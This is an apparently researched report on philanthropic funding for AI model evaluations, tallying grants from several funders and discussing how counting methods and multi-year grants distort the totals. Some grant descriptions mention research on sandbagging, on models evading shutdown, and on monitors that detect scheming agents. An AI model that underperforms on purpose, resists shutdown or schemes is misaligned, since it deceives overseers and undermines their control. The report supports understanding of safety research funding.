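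METR's increase came mainly from one part of the fund's process. Since 2024 the fund has divided its recommenders into a Main Track and two smaller tracks, one that gives extra weight to freedom and one that gives extra weight to fairness.

| Source of METR's recommendation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $166,000 | $192,000 |
| Freedom Track | $2,000 | $265,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $15,000 |
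| Synthetic mean recommender | $36,000 | $76,000 |

The Freedom Track accounts for 76% of the increase. Mowshowitz, who sat on that track in both years, said he had held back in 2024 because he preferred to spend his limited money on groups that would struggle to find another donor. He thought METR's evaluations were excellent, but so did everyone else, including donors outside the usual circle, and METR's budget was fast outgrowing the fund's.

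This fund can therefore make a small grant to an organization it rates highly. The following year the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million, up from $3.29 million, which probably let its members fund organizations further down their lists. METR's acceptance of a Matching Pledge would also have helped. Neither explanation requires greater interest in evaluations.

The Main Track's contribution to METR hardly changed between the two years, although the track's publicly named members were entirely different. This is mild evidence that the people the fund chooses view METR consistently. Palisade's support was less stable. All $586,000 of its 2024 money came from the Main Track and none from the synthetic mean recommender, which suggests that it had one or two strong supporters and little backing from the rest. By contrast, 74% of FAR AI's 2025 recommendation came from the synthetic mean recommender.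 SecureBio's entire 2025 recommendation came from the Main Track, so a different choice of six people could have changed the wide count considerably.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also published how its recommenders would have allocated a larger budget. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists nothing for METR from an additional $5 million and $120,000 from an additional $10 million. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists $220,000 for METR from an additional $5 million and $1,210,000 from an additional $15 million, the largest amount for any recipient on the list.

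With that extra $15 million, METR's share of the 2025 round would have been 3.6% instead of 1.6%. No donor promised this money, but the simulations show that METR was just below the cutoff for much larger support, so its share depended heavily on how much Tallinn chose to give that year.

Tallinn's stated priorities don't settle the matter either. Liron Shapira, a recommender in the 2026 round, summarizes them in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) as a long list of ways to restrict AI or steer it in a better direction, including speed limits on training, liability laws, certification of large data centers and committees that could veto a model's release. His summary doesn't list model testing separately, though a veto committee would presumably want test results. The fund ran a special round for safeguards in computer hardware in 2024, but none of its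 rounds through 2025 was just for evaluations. Evaluation groups compete with all its other applicants, whereas Open Philanthropy's benchmark call set money aside for testing in advance.

### What "general support" hides

The S-Process produces a value for each applicant, not for each of its activities. A recommender can favor FAR AI because of its tests, its other research or its events, and the table will list the purpose as "General support" in each case. The recommenders' reasons might help to classify the grant, but the table doesn't include them.

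How ARC's grants are counted depends on the wording in the purpose column. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists a late-2022 recommendation of $2,179,000 for ARC as a whole, which belongs only in the wide count. In the next round the fund recommended $3,247,000 specifically for the Evals Team. The narrow count for METR and its predecessor therefore rises from zero to $3.2 million between the two rounds, even if ARC had been spending much of its earlier grant on the same team. By 2024 METR and ARC had separate entries, and ARC's $197,000 that year belongs in neither count.

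Neither count includes grants on the basis of an organization's name alone. Both therefore exclude the $338,000 for "Missing Measures" on the 2025 list, which might sound like a testing project but whose stated purpose is only "General support of Missing Measures".

Even with the correct list of recipients, estimates of how much went to evaluations can vary widely. If Palisade, FAR AI and SecureBio each spent a fifth of their 2025 grants on evaluations, the total, including all of METR's money, would be $1.1 million, or 3.2% of the round. If they each spent four-fifths, it would be $2.8 million, or 8.1%. The fund's records give no basis for choosing between these figures.

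### The 2026 round

The fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, it expected to announce the main recommendations in September and pay the grants before the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have published the recommendations by 7 October, so the table above stops at 2025.

Shares for 2026 will need to be calculated from the main round alone to be comparable with earlier years. About 30% of the planned money is for three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which have their own applicants and recommenders. If METR received $548,000 again and every round gave out the midpoint of its planned range, that would be 1.8% of all the money but 2.6% of the main round.

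Similar grants may also start to come from Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-Process to distribute money from several donors. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the platform expected to make about $20 million in grants in its first round, with recommendations due around 23 October. Those grants won't belong in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total, even where the same recommenders chose them.

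## How much did the Long-Term Future Fund give to evaluation work?

The Long-Term Future Fund gave very little to evaluations. Its list of grants for May 2023 to March 2024 totals about $4.95 million. Of that, $75,117 went to evaluations by the narrow count and $173,117 by the wide count. Interpretability research received at least eight times as much. The list shows no clear shift toward evaluations, and the records after March 2024 are too sparse to show one.

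### What the payout report covers

The best evidence is a payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covering 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2024. In that period the fund recommended $6,290,550 and paid out $5,363,105 through 141 grants.

The report has no total for evaluations, but it describes most of the grants individually, with seven highlighted in the text and 122 listed in a table. A $40,000 grant to Logan Smith seems to appear in both places, and counting it once leaves 128 grants. The fund left out another 13 at the grantees' request, which brings the number to 141.

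The 128 grants add up to $4,949,492, an average of just under $39,000. With the $529,819 for the 13 unreported grants, the total is $5.48 million, about 2% more than the fund had paid. Some grantees may not have received or needed the full amount. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, finished his master's degree early and didn't need all of his $40,680.

That still leaves about $0.81 million of recommended money unaccounted for. The fund accepted 159 applications but paid only 141 grants, so most of this money was probably meant for the 18 it hadn't paid.

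Eleven grants in the table, worth $501,857 in total, are dated April 2024, just after the period ends. The count below includes them because the fund's own total of 141 seems to include them too.

### The evaluation grants

Four grants fit one of the two counts:

| Recipient | What the grant paid for | Amount | Award date | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer | Computing power for an instruction-following benchmark | $1,500 | Not given | Narrow |
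| Prompt Human | Six months of "Model Psychology and Evaluation research" | $43,159 | November 2023 | Narrow |
| Teunis van der Weij | Four months of research on personas and sandbagging | $30,458 | April 2024 | Narrow |
| Palisade Research | Start-up costs | $98,000 | July 2023 | Wide only |

Clymer's benchmark tests whether a model trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follows them on hard ones. According to the payout report, the model often doesn't, even when it is very probably capable of answering correctly. The project shows that a benchmark can be cheap to build when the researcher only needs to rent chips.

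Van der Weij's grant is the least certain of the three in the narrow count, because its description mentions sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but not testing. Still, researchers can hardly study sandbagging without testing models. Excluding the grant would lower the narrow count to $44,659.

Palisade's grant covered a six-month stipend for its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, and the new organization's running costs. Palisade planned to study how AI could be used for attacks and to build two or three demonstrations for US policymakers, in time for Senator Schumer's work on an AI bill. The grant belongs only in the wide count, as do the much larger grants Palisade later received from other funders.

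The narrow count is 1.5% of the listed money, and the wide count is 3.5%. Unlike Open Philanthropy's share, these shares change little with the choice of denominator. About $440,000 of the listed money went to biosecurity, rationality meetups and other work with little connection to AI, and excluding it raises the shares to 1.7% and 3.8%. Dividing by the full $6.29 million that the fund recommended lowers them to 1.2% and 2.8%.

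The definition matters more. Nine other grants, worth $314,319, are borderline:

- Five ($152,551) paid for studies of how models behave, on subjects such as whether they evade shutdown and how much they can infer about a user.
- Two ($97,618) paid for tests of methods for supervising AI. One was Roman Soletskyi's benchmark for scalable oversight, and the other was Yoav Tzfati's project to find weaknesses in debate, in which AI systems argue a question in front of a judge.
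- Two ($64,150) had evaluation as one aim among several.

Adding all nine would bring the total to $487,436, or 9.8% of the money on the list. That would overstate evaluation funding, because the supervision projects test methods rather than models and the behavior studies mostly examine what causes the behavior.

A keyword search would have been misleading here too. Four grants have "evaluat" in their stated purpose, but only one of them, the grant to Prompt Human, is in the table above. Another went to an anonymous researcher to "evaluate the security of new biotechnology advances".

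### Interpretability received far more

Twenty-eight grants on the list have the word "interpretability" in their stated purpose. They total $1,442,326, or 29% of the money. One of them is the largest grant on the list, $275,000 to an anonymous grantee for a platform for interpretability research on language models.

This method is crude because it includes grants that were only partly for interpretability, such as $75,000 to Thomas Kwa for research on "interpretability and control". It also misses at least nine grants, worth $335,091, whose descriptions use other terms for work on the inside of models, such as "modularity" or "sparse coding". Including those nine raises the total to $1.78 million, or 36%.

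| Type of work | Amount | Share of listed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, narrow count | $75,117 | 1.5% |
| Evaluations, wide count | $173,117 | 3.5% |
| Interpretability, by keyword | $1,442,326 | 29% |
| Interpretability, including the nine other grants | $1,777,417 | 36% |

The size of the fund's grants probably explains part of the difference. One person with a stipend and some computing power can do useful interpretability research, and much of this money went to individuals for a few months to a year. Every grant on the list is below $300,000, the low end that Open Philanthropy's 2023 call gave for an agent benchmark.

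The number of applications may also have affected how much the fund gave to evaluations. When a reader asked why it gave so little to AI policy, someone replying on the fund's behalf blamed a low number of applications and added that many people do better in an existing organization than on their own. The reply didn't mention evaluations, but the same could be true of them, since a person who wanted to test models could look for a job at METR or Apollo. The fund did know about evaluation work, because one of its part-time managers, Lawrence Chan, had a day job at ARC Evals, METR's predecessor.

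### A higher bar for interpretability

The fund decided to become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a model produces its output. Zhang and colleagues explain that other organizations were now funding and hiring in this area, so the fund's money was less needed.

The fund's grantees had contributed to that change. Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, for instance, used sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, believed Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund supported in this area.

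The fund called the new policy a "mild/moderate" change. It remained broadly optimistic about mechanistic interpretability but hoped to encourage technical safety work on other agendas. It didn't say which ones, so the decision isn't evidence that the fund wanted more evaluations.

### Does the list show a move toward evaluations?

The table of grants can be split into two six-month periods for comparison. The six highlighted grants that aren't in the table have no award dates, so the figures below exclude them.

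| Award date | All grants | Interpretability, by keyword | Evaluations, narrow | Evaluations, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to October 2023 | $1.93M | $507,626 (26%) | $0 | $98,000 (5.1%) |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | $2.70M | $894,700 (33%) | $73,617 (2.7%) | $73,617 (2.7%) |

The narrow count rises from zero and the wide count falls, but three grants account for both changes. If Palisade had applied four months later, the wide count would have risen. The increase in interpretability's share is no more reliable, because without the $275,000 platform grant the share would have been 26% in both periods.

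A better test would compare the list with earlier giving. In the fund's previous payout report, which covers 2022 and early 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report 327 paid grants worth $12.16 million. Until someone sorts those grants by the same rules, there is no baseline for the fund's spending on evaluations.

The fund's later statements don't suggest that it was planning a shift. In an appeal for donations in late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund set out what it wanted to support:

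- technical safety researchers early in their careers, especially those outside universities and AI companies
- people moving into the field in mid-career, and graduates of the MATS training program
- information security aimed at preventing catastrophes
- AI control, which looks for ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm

The only mention of evaluations is a hope that governments would run their own within three to five years. Some of the listed priorities could still lead to evaluation grants. Control research includes tests of safeguards, and van der Weij's sandbagging project was itself an extension of his work at MATS. Any such grants would have supported individual researchers rather than come through a program like Open Philanthropy's benchmark call.

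### Unreported and anonymous grants

Thirteen grantees, who together received $529,819, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. The fund's totals include this money, but outsiders can't tell what it was for, so a count by purpose will miss these grants. Another 25 grantees asked the fund to leave out their names. Their grants, including $275,000 for the interpretability platform, are still listed with an amount and a purpose, so readers can classify them.

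Most of the anonymous entries have descriptions clear enough to classify. The two vaguest, for "research expenses" and "productivity/research related expenses", total only $6,020. Some named grants are harder to classify, such as $40,000 to Michael Parker for "Project support".

The report puts the anonymous grants at $790,251, but the 25 entries add up to $1,008,613. The lower figure may include only money that the fund had already paid. This section uses the amounts in the individual entries.

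The unreported grants are about 10% of the money paid out, slightly less than the 12% in the previous report, when 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked for their grants not to be reported. If the unreported grants resembled the rest of the list, they would include $8,000 to $19,000 for evaluations. They may differ, though, since Zhang writes that one purpose of private grants was to let people work on information that could be dangerous if it spread, and testing whether a model can help make a weapon might well produce such information.

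Even if all 13 grants had been for evaluations, the wide count would rise to $702,936, or 12.8% of a total that includes them, and interpretability would still have received twice as much.

### After March 2024

The main source for later grants is EA Funds' grants database, which lists 1,591 grants from all of the organization's funds between 2017 and 2025. Visitors can filter it by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by purpose.

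A later grant supported Joshua Clymer again, along with several collaborators. Longterm Wiki lists the recipient as Dioptra, an "informal research group working on evals", and the purpose as summer stipends and a research budget for "technical safety standards projects". The grant isn't in the payout report. Clymer's $1,500 benchmark was his first technical safety project, so the stipends were probably for the summer of 2024 or later.

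Dioptra's grant fits the narrow count reasonably well because it funds the budget of a group that mainly works on evaluations, which is close to general support. A search of the purpose text alone would miss it, since the description mentions standards rather than tests. Longterm Wiki matched the grantee and amount to a copy of the database in April 2026, but its record doesn't include the amount or the date. The narrow count after March 2024 is therefore at least $30,458, from van der Weij's grant, plus whatever Dioptra received.

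The two payout reports cover 468 of the more than 820 grants the fund made over its lifetime, and about half of the nearly $35 million it gave. The remaining grants, which could include more evaluation work, date from the fund's first five years and from after March 2024.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* guesses that the fund gave $3 million a year, which implies roughly $7 million between March 2024 and August 2026. If evaluations kept the same shares as before, they received about $100,000 to $250,000 of that. Both assumptions are weak, but even four times this estimate would be less than some single grants from Open Philanthropy's benchmark call.

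### The fund's closure

The fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). The old fund no longer accepts applications or donations (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

The managers had decided to step back together. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other funders now make many small grants of a kind that was rare in 2017, and that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants they most wanted to make, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, had also created legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. The statement doesn't mention evaluations.

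The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers planned to give roughly $0.9 million to the successor and distribute the other $2.8 million themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons and partly to people who had already applied to the fund. A single $200,000 grant from that balance to an evaluation group would exceed the wide count for 2023–24.

It may be hard to tell which grants the fund's last money paid for. On Lightcone Commons, donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. If the fund put in $2.8 million of a $20 million round, it would pay about 14% of a grant that every donor supported.

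### What the successor has promised to publish

The Transformative AI Fund, led full-time by Lowe Lundin, mainly supports technical AI safety and AI governance. It expects most grants to be under $150,000 and very few to be over $300,000, so it is no more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund was to pay for an expensive benchmark. It could still give an evaluation group its first funding, as the Long-Term Future Fund did for Palisade.

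The fund's reporting should become more regular, because EA Funds has promised to publish a report every quarter, at least initially. It has also promised to keep listing public grants in the existing database. The reports will break down the grants by cause area and size, and explain why the fund made a representative few of them. The database will omit private grants, but the reports' totals will include them.

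That would partly fix the problem of the 13 unreported grants, because readers would at least learn which cause areas such grants went to. But if the reports use broad categories such as "technical AI safety", readers still couldn't count the evaluation grants, because they couldn't tell a private grant for testing models from one for interpretability.

EA Funds expects to publish the first report before the end of 2026. It doesn't appear to have done so by 7 October.

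## Which evaluation grants came from other funders?

The largest known grant for AI testing is missing from the three funders' lists. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors organized through the nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for METR and the RAND Corporation to test AI models, more than Open Philanthropy's entire benchmark program. The other outside grants are far smaller, and many have no published amount. Including this money makes the 2024 rise in evaluation funding larger, but the evaluation share still falls in 2025.

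### METR's income

About $17 million of the $38 million was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR planned to use it to develop tests of how well AI systems act on their own, and to help companies and governments run those tests. The other $21 million or so presumably went to RAND, whose tests of AI systems mainly assess how people could misuse them. The joint project, Canary, aims to make it possible by 2027 to run rigorous safety tests on any new AI system before its release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024). Both parts fit the narrow count. RAND is a policy institute, but the stated purpose of its share is testing.

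A recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round wrote on a forum that METR hadn't received Open Philanthropy money recently. METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving among its supporters either, though it says there are "many others".

| Source of METR's income | Amount | Date | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audacious Project | About $17M | Announced October 2024 | Philanthropic |
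| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $4.0M recommended, including METR's predecessor | 2023–2025 | Philanthropic |
| Other foundations, pooled funds and individuals | Not published | Various | Philanthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not published | Not published | Government |
| European AI Office | A "small part" of income | Not published | Government contract |
| AI companies | No money, but free model access and use | Ongoing | Company support in kind |

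The known amounts come to about $21 million, and the three lists would miss four-fifths of it.

METR's tax filing shows a larger gap for 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists METR's revenue that year as $13.64 million, including $13.60 million in contributions and nothing from fees for services. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $204,000 recommendation for 2024 equals 1.5% of those contributions.

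The filing is an imperfect measure of new philanthropy. Contributions on this form can include government grants. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 exactly equaled its surplus for the year, which suggests that it began the year with nothing on its own books. Any money the Alignment Research Center transferred when METR became independent would probably also count as a contribution. The Audacious grant is larger than the year's total contributions, so METR can't have recorded all of it in 2024.

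METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, so $17 million would cover about two years at that rate.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments of their models. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) or donations made at their direction. This rule used to be looser. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that individual employees could give as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of METR's funding. Some newer grants to METR may therefore replace donations it no longer takes.

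The missing amounts may remain undisclosed because METR's confidentiality policy covers funding, among other subjects (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

### Apollo Research's income

For Apollo Research, the position is reversed, because every known amount comes from the three funders.

| Source of Apollo's income | Amount | Date | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, startup costs | $1,535,480 | June 2023 | Philanthropic |
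| Open Philanthropy, general support | $2,178,700 | May 2024 | Philanthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,133,500 recommended | 2023–2024 | Philanthropic |
| AI Safety Fund | Not published | After June 2025 | Company and philanthropic |
| Clients, for evaluations | Not published | Ongoing | Fees |
| Investors | Not published | Announced January 2026 | Private investment |

When Apollo Research launched in 2023, it had some starter funding and estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists a grant of slightly more than that. It isn't clear whether this grant was the starter funding or the additional money Apollo needed.

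Adding the startup grant to the $397,350 for Matthew Kenney's benchmark work raises Open Philanthropy's confirmed evaluation total for 2022 and 2023 to $1.93 million. Its named grants for 2024 come to at least $20.8 million, about 11 times that total, compared with more than 50 times if the startup grant is left out.

Apollo Research has no tax filing comparable to METR's for those years. It was a project of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that received donations on its behalf. During that arrangement, Apollo described its funding as primarily philanthropic.

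Apollo Research also charges for its work. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay fair market value and won't take other grants or investments from organizations whose models it evaluates. METR refuses payment for assessments to try to protect its independence. An AI company could therefore pay Apollo for a test that METR would need donors to fund, and only METR's test would appear in a count of philanthropic money.

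In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It had raised a first round of investment, led by the venture firm 50Y, to develop products such as monitoring tools for AI coding agents. Philanthropy would continue to fund some of its research and its governance work.

That investment belongs in neither count because the investors bought a stake in a company. If products become a large part of Apollo's work, testing may no longer be its main activity, and later grants for its general support would move from the narrow count to the wide one. The old nonprofit may also use its remaining money to support other people's evaluation work. Counting those grants as new philanthropy would double-count money that donors had already given to Apollo.

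### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manages the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 and has more than $10 million. The fund mixes company and philanthropic money. The four companies contributed, as did Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that together received more than $5 million. The Forum published it after taking over the fund from the Meridian Institute, which had announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The announcement gives the title of each project but not the size of each grant.

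Judging by the titles, five projects clearly involve evaluation:

- Faculty AI, for automated red-teaming of biosecurity risks
- FutureHouse, for benchmarks of AI-driven experimental design
- Nemesys Insights, for a benchmark and a study of how much AI improves people's performance
- SecureBio, for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm
- The University of Illinois, for cybersecurity tests of agents that use computers

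Two more grants are borderline. Morgan State University is comparing people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, which could measure either a dangerous ability or ordinary productivity. FAR.AI is "quantifying the safety-adversary gap" in language models, which sounds like testing but could also be research on defenses.

Apollo, one of the other four recipients, received its grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. The grant therefore falls outside the narrow count, even though Apollo is an evaluation organization. The remaining three recipients work on detecting biological threats or on overseeing and regulating groups of AI agents.

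If all 11 grants were the same size, the five clear cases would have received about $2.3 million and the seven possible cases about $3.2 million, but the actual sizes could differ a lot. The Forum also doesn't say how much of the fund came from companies, so this money needs to be listed separately from purely philanthropic grants. Tallinn's contribution is philanthropic, but nobody has published the figures needed to divide every grant among the fund's donors.

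### Founders Pledge, Longview and Manifund

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, published a short but unusually clear list for early 2026. In Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), three of the five grants are for evaluation:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Tests of whether models manipulate people, for the European AI Office's consortium | $500,000 |
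| Apart Research | A six-month task force testing for manipulation, also for the Office | $200,000 |
| EvalEval Coalition | A public dashboard for comparing evaluation results | $63,000 |

These add up to $763,000, or 66% of the $1.16 million in the five grants. The dashboard is borderline because it presents results without running new tests, but the narrow count already includes a similar dashboard from SecureBio. Excluding this borderline dashboard lowers the share to 60%.

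Founders Pledge chose these grants because the European AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and lacked the capacity to test for manipulation itself. This is evidence of a regulator's demand for testing, which Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call didn't have. But a single grant of $500,000 accounts for most of the evaluation money, and there is no earlier period for comparison. Members of Founders Pledge gave $200,000 of the $763,000 directly, so a list of payments from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund would show only $563,000.

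Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has disclosed much less. The 2024 report on its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, covers about $1.3 million in new grants. Longview lists their purposes as policy, governance and diplomacy, and none as evaluations. In 2025, according to Longview, the fund raised $1.5 million and made six grants, some to groups testing AI capabilities and the potential for biological misuse. That is a move toward evaluations, but its size is unclear without the individual grant amounts.

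The public fund is also a poor guide to Longview's overall grantmaking, which directed more than $50 million in 2025 across AI, nuclear weapons and other risks. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors. Longterm Wiki reports that one private fund, the Frontier AI Fund, paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations in its first nine months, but that total doesn't show what the money was for. METR thanks Longview's pooled funds for support, so at least some Longview money reached an evaluation organization.

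Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* announces that the public fund is closing and that a final grant report should follow later in 2026, after which outsiders will have even less information about grants.

Manifund, by contrast, publishes nearly everything. It gives budgets to "regrantors", people who choose projects themselves and often explain their choices in public. Between April 2025 and June 2026, they made 146 grants worth about $2.0 million, as Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows. About $116,000 of that, or 6%, fits the narrow count:

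- $50,000 for Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests (October 2025)
- $41,000 for research on models' choice of attacks and their hacking abilities (January 2026)
- $19,000 for estimating models' capabilities from test results (April 2025)
- About $6,000 for two small benchmarking projects

The wide count could reach $363,000, or 18%. It adds $97,000 for AI Digest, which makes explainers and demonstrations of AI, and $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney. Manifund's short description of Lyptus doesn't mention testing, so counting that grant requires more information about the group.

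Joel Becker gave AI Digest $72,000, saying he wanted to see AI systems evaluated outside the constraints of ordinary benchmarks. Neel Nanda gave it $5,000 and praised its explainers. Based on these published reasons, a reader could reasonably count Becker's grants as evaluation funding and leave out Nanda's.

### What counts as philanthropic money?

The source of the money should determine whether it counts as philanthropic, even when the same people would use the results. FAR.AI and METR both work with the European AI Office. FAR.AI's $500,000 came from private donors and is philanthropic, whereas METR's contract is with the Office itself and is government income. The UK AI Security Institute's support for METR is also government money, although METR lists it alongside its donors.

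The count should also exclude fees from AI companies. OpenAI, for example, covered SecureBio's costs for evaluating GPT-5.5. FAR.AI charges commercial developers market rates where practical but limits their payments to 10% of its annual revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*. These payments may fund the same kind of test as a grant, so total spending on outside evaluations is higher than any philanthropic count, but the published information isn't enough to tell by how much.

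Free model access is harder to value because neither the companies nor METR publishes a price for it. Without it, METR would have to pay to use the models or run fewer tests. Adding an estimate of its value to the philanthropic total would make METR look more dependent on donors than it is.

Private donors can also give money to each other. Open Philanthropy's largest listed grant to Longview was $15,961,273 in general support, in October 2024. If any of that money reached an evaluation group, adding Longview's grants to Open Philanthropy's would count it twice.

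### The effect on the shift

The Audacious grant makes the 2024 increase look much stronger. The overview of AI safety funding that put the 2024 total at $111.2 million can't have included it, because the five smallest entries there add up to only $14.5 million and the four larger ones belong to other funders. Adding the grant to both the evaluation money and the total gives these shares:

| Evaluation money included for 2024 | Amount | Total for all funders | Share |
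|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks | $25M | $111.2M | 22% |
| Plus METR's part of Canary | $42M | $128.2M | 33% |
| Plus all of Canary | $63M | $149.2M | 42% |

Adding one omitted grant can nearly double the estimate for the whole field, which is a good reason not to treat the three lists as a sample of philanthropic evaluation funding.

Counting all of Canary in 2024 also makes the later decline look steeper, perhaps misleadingly. The project's plan runs to 2027. If its donors paid the $38 million in equal parts from 2025 to 2027, each year would get about $12.7 million. Adding that to the wide count of Open Philanthropy's named evaluation grants for 2025 would raise it from $12.7 million to $25.4 million, roughly what the funder reported for agent benchmarks in 2024. The apparent fall in dollars could then be partly due to assigning all of Canary to 2024, but there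 is no way to check without a payment schedule.

The evaluation share still fell. If Canary's $12.7 million is added to both the evaluation money and Coefficient Giving's technical safety total of $157 million, evaluations would be 15% of technical safety money in 2025. The smaller outside grants would change this little. The seven possible evaluation projects at the AI Safety Fund, the wide count at Manifund and the three Founders Pledge grants come to about $4.3 million, and some of that is company money or dates from 2026. Longview's private grants could add more, but evaluations would have needed tens of millions of dollars to keep their 2024 share.

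Canary is also weak evidence that AI safety donors changed their priorities. The Audacious Project's other grantees in 2024 included a forensic anthropology team, a school meals program and a coral reef foundation. The Audacious Project's donors gave a lot of new money to AI testing, but there is no sign that they took it from interpretability or other safety research.

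## What do the public records omit or count twice?

The funders' records leave out some evaluation money, so most totals are somewhat too low. Regranting inflates totals, because two funders can list the same dollar. The most serious distortion is in timing, because funders record a multi-year grant in the year they award it. This exaggerates the fall in evaluation dollars after 2024 and may even hide a rise.

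### Grants that funders don't publish

In late 2024, Open Philanthropy said it published almost all of its grants. It gave three reasons for leaving one out:

- Publication could endanger the grantee, for example in a country whose government targets people who run charities.
- Opponents could use the information to prepare against work on a contentious political issue.
- The grantee had asked for privacy.

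Coefficient Giving now says it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants and gives similar reasons for the exceptions. Its *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* tells grantees that basic information about all grants is published online by default, whereas its *Privacy Policy* (2026) mentions only "many grants". A privacy policy has to cover every exception, so the weaker wording isn't good evidence that the funder has become more secretive.

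None of these statements gives an amount. For evaluations, the best available upper limit comes from the 2023 benchmark call, where about $6.1 million of the reported $25 million has no named recipient. Unpublished grants could therefore account for up to a quarter of that program, but the real share is probably much lower because contracts and unlabeled grants may explain part of the gap.

Judging by the funder's reasons for not publishing some grants, grants for political work are more likely to be missing from the public data than grants for benchmarks. Leaving out political work doesn't change evaluations' share of technical safety funding, but it overstates their share of all AI safety funding. For example, if evaluations received $25 million of a public total of $100 million, including another $10 million in unpublished policy grants would lower their share from 25% to about 23%.

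The Long-Term Future Fund at least reports the total value of the grants it doesn't make public. In its last payout report, that total was $529,819, or about 10% of the money it paid out.

Public records can also list grants that never went ahead, but this error is negligible for Coefficient Giving. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, over 99.5% of the grants that its senior staff conditionally approve receive money. At that rate, about one of the 226 public grants from 2025 would go unpaid. The risk is much greater for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because some of its recommendations are conditional pledges.

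### Is there still a full download?

Open Philanthropy used to offer its whole database as one file. Coefficient Giving describes a separate database for each of its funds and doesn't mention a combined download. EA Funds still offers a single file covering all its funds.

*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced an independent website that combines several funders' grant lists. Within hours, a reader noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own page for farm animal welfare listed newer ones. Foerster fixed the problem the same day. Anyone who used the site before then to total 2025 grants could have missed several months of them, so it's worth checking the newest entry in any copy against the funder's own page.

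### Multi-year grants

Entering the whole of a multi-year grant under one date matters most for 2024, when Open Philanthropy made nearly all of its benchmark grants.

The named evaluation grants total $20.8 million for 2024 and, on the narrow count, $6.5 million for 2025. The calculation below treats every 2024 grant as paying for two years of work, half in each year. It uses the known terms of two large 2025 grants, three years for Berkeley's $3.39 million and two years for Stanford's $1.92 million, and treats the other 2025 grants as lasting one year.

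| Year | Full amount in the year of award | Spread over the grant's term |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $20.8M | $10.4M |
| 2025 | $6.5M | $13.7M |

In the last column, the 2025 figure combines $10.4 million carried over from 2024 with $3.3 million for the first year of the new grants. As a result, the column shows a rise of about a third instead of a fall of more than two-thirds.

The result depends heavily on how long the 2024 grants lasted. Two years is the longest term Open Philanthropy had in mind for benchmark grants. With 18-month terms, the figures would still fall, from $13.9 million in 2024 to $10.2 million in 2025. The two years' figures would be equal if the terms were about 21 months.

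Even if each grant is spread over the years it covers, the evaluation share still falls from 2024 to 2025, because other technical safety grants can last several years too. If all the grants ran for two years, and grants from before 2024 are ignored, the named evaluation grants would be 45% of technical safety money in 2024 and about 13% in 2025, compared with 4% in 2025 without spreading.

Some entries also combine more than one grant. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* covers two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work the funder was ceasing to support. Combining them doesn't change the total, but it makes the grant count too low and the average grant too large.

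### Fiscal sponsors

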